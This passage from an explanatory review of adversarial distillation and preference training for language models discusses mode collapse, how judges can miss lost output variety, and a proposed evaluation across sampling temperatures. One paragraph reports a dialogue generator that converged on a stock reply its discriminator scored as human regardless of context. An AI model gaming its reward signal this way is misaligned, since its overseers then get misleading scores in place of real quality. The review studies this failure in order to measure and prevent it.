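Ye and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two divergences with a toy experiment. The teacher is a mixture of Gaussian distributions over ten possible outputs. The student is a single Gaussian, so it has only one peak, and it learns from samples of the teacher's output without access to the teacher's probabilities. The SFT student spread its probability across all ten outputs. The adversarial student, trained with REINFORCE, concentrated its probability on the parts of the teacher's distribution that it could reach.

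Ye and colleagues say this narrower coverage makes distillation more effective for language models. Suppose the teacher's output distribution had two equal, well-separated peaks, at 2 and 7. The SFT student's most likely outputs would be 4 and 5, which the teacher almost never produces. The adversarial student would concentrate its outputs near one of the peaks, which is better for a user who wants one good answer.

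However, a language model may not have to drop a peak as a single Gaussian does, because a model with 7 billion parameters can give many kinds of answer to the same prompt. The toy experiment doesn't show how much of a real teacher's range such a model can't reproduce. GPT-4o's grades don't show this either, because a student could earn higher grades by writing better answers of every kind. Narrow coverage is a drawback for anyone who samples several answers and keeps the best, since that works only if the answers differ.

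### Lost variety that a judge can miss

The KL argument assumes that the judge has the exact frequency of each of the reference author's answers. A real judge has to estimate these frequencies from examples, and a small one may fail to detect that much of the variety has gone. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) tested this with images. Earlier theory suggested that a generator could fool the best discriminator of a given size with a number of distinct images roughly proportional to that size. The researchers trained GANs with eight sizes of discriminator, keeping the other settings fixed. The variety of the images grew almost linearly with the discriminator's size before levelling off, though they call this a crude first test.

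Text discriminators now have billions of parameters, but they have a problem that those image discriminators didn't. In GAD, each prompt comes with one teacher answer, and the discriminator scores answers one at a time. If a student always gave the same answer to a given prompt, and it was one the teacher might well have given, its answers across 200,000 prompts would look as varied as the teacher's. Only a discriminator that had memorised the student's answer to each prompt could detect that the student never gives another. SFT also has one reference answer per prompt, but its loss is high whenever the student is certain of one answer and the teacher gives a different one.

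A judge can detect a phrase the model overuses across prompts far more easily than it can detect that eight answers to one prompt are alike. Pairing each answer with the expert's, as RARO does, may not help. On Countdown, any correct expression can tie with the expert's, so a policy that always solves a puzzle the same way gets the same reward as one that finds several solutions.

Even the more visible kind of collapse, where a model gives similar replies to different prompts, has occurred with text. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) trained a dialogue generator against a discriminator of human and machine replies. The generator converged on a pattern of reply that the discriminator classified as human in most conversations, whatever the other speaker had said. The researchers added a second classifier, trained to tell the real reply from a randomly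 chosen one, and used the geometric mean of the two scores. A stock reply that scored 0.9 with the first and 0.01 with the second would then get only about 0.09. They also varied the generator's sampling temperature from 0.3 up to 100.

### What the experiments measured

The benchmark averages for SPIN and the methods meant to fix it can't show whether a model lost variety, because they score one response per question. The ratings in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, which come from reward models, GPT-4 and people, can't show this either. Other measurements from these methods are more informative, but most measure variety only indirectly.

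Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of GAR's generator, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For the Qwen 7B model, mean entropy was 5.27% before training and 5.20% after, while accuracy on AIME24 rose by 7.3 points. The model had become more certain about routine tokens, but among tokens where it had any uncertainty, mean entropy on correct solutions was higher than before training. They conclude that the model stays exploratory where a decision matters.

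This is good evidence against a general collapse, but average entropy can miss the loss of a whole method. Suppose a model is uncertain at only one token, where it chooses between two methods with equal probability. That choice has an entropy of $\log 2\approx 0.69$, so dropping one method would lower the average over a 1,000-token solution by only about 0.0007. Liu and colleagues also compare GAR only with the model before training, so the result doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect. They sampled ten solutions per problem in each training run, so they could have counted the problems solved at least once, but they report only the average accuracy of single attempts.

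RARO's tournaments give a lower bound on that kind of count. The critic can choose a correct answer only if the policy wrote one, so with the 7B model at least 68.4% of the DeepMath problems had a correct answer among the 16. That is well above the accuracy of single answers, so the policy's answers to the same problem still varied, although perhaps only in whether they contained a small mistake. The untrained 7B model reached 50.8% in its own tournaments, but that is also a lower bound, so the two figures can't show whether training widened or narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. For poetry, Cai and colleagues don't report how similar the 16 poems were.

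The most direct comparison of success over many attempts comes from R-AIRL, whose models tied with SFT or came close when given ten attempts per arithmetic problem. GAD's count of shared word sequences compares the student's answers with the teacher's, not with one another. *SPACE* instead plots the probability of the reference answers, which fell during SPIN's first round and rose during SPACE's. Lost variety would lower this probability, but other shifts in probability could too. A rise could come from memorising the training answers, so a proper test would use reference answers that the model hasn't seen.

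Reinforcement learning may also reduce variety even without a discriminator. Liu and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, including *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, as warnings that its gains often come with collapsing entropy and less diverse output. The warning applies to the reinforcement learning step that GAD, RARO and GAR share, but less to their reward. A fixed answer check rewards every correct solution equally, however often the model repeats it, whereas an ideal discriminator lowers an answer's score once the model overuses it. Adversarial training could therefore, in principle, preserve more variety than training with an answer check.

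### A fair test across temperatures

To test this, one would train several copies of the same model on the same prompts. One copy would get SFT, one would train against a frozen judge, one against an updated judge and, where possible, one with an answer check. The original model, without this training, would be another baseline. Each model would then write 16 answers to every held-out prompt at several sampling temperatures. A single temperature isn't enough because lowering it trades variety for quality, as earlier work on text GANs showed.

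Researchers should measure quality with something not used in training, such as correct answers or human ratings. For mathematics, they could measure variety by the number of different methods among the correct solutions and the share of problems solved at least once. For open-ended writing, they could use a classifier like the one in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which predicts whether two answers to the same prompt are conceptually distinct. That classifier was trained on 4,064 pairs of answers. A language model that detects entailment labeled the pairs using the first 200 tokens of each answer, and a pair counted as alike only if each answer entailed the other.

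Under that rule, a correct answer and one that contradicts it count as distinct, so a model could raise its variety score by making mistakes. A fair test therefore has to plot variety against quality, with one curve per model and one point per temperature. It should also compare answers of similar length, since GAD's are longer than its teacher's and long answers have more room to differ. Several reference answers per prompt would show how much the author's answers vary, which is the level to aim for. GAD's researchers could get these by sampling GPT-5-Chat repeatedly, but a published poem provides only one.

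The curves would distinguish a model that chooses an answer less often from one that has almost entirely lost it. Suppose a single token decides between two methods, and after training the model chooses the second 2% of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which raises the second method's probability to 12.5%. If training had reduced that probability to one in a million, the same change would raise it to only 0.1%, and a temperature high enough to restore it would fill the rest of the answer with errors. The test should also cover checkpoints from throughout training, because a model that cycles between kinds of answer could look narrow at each one.
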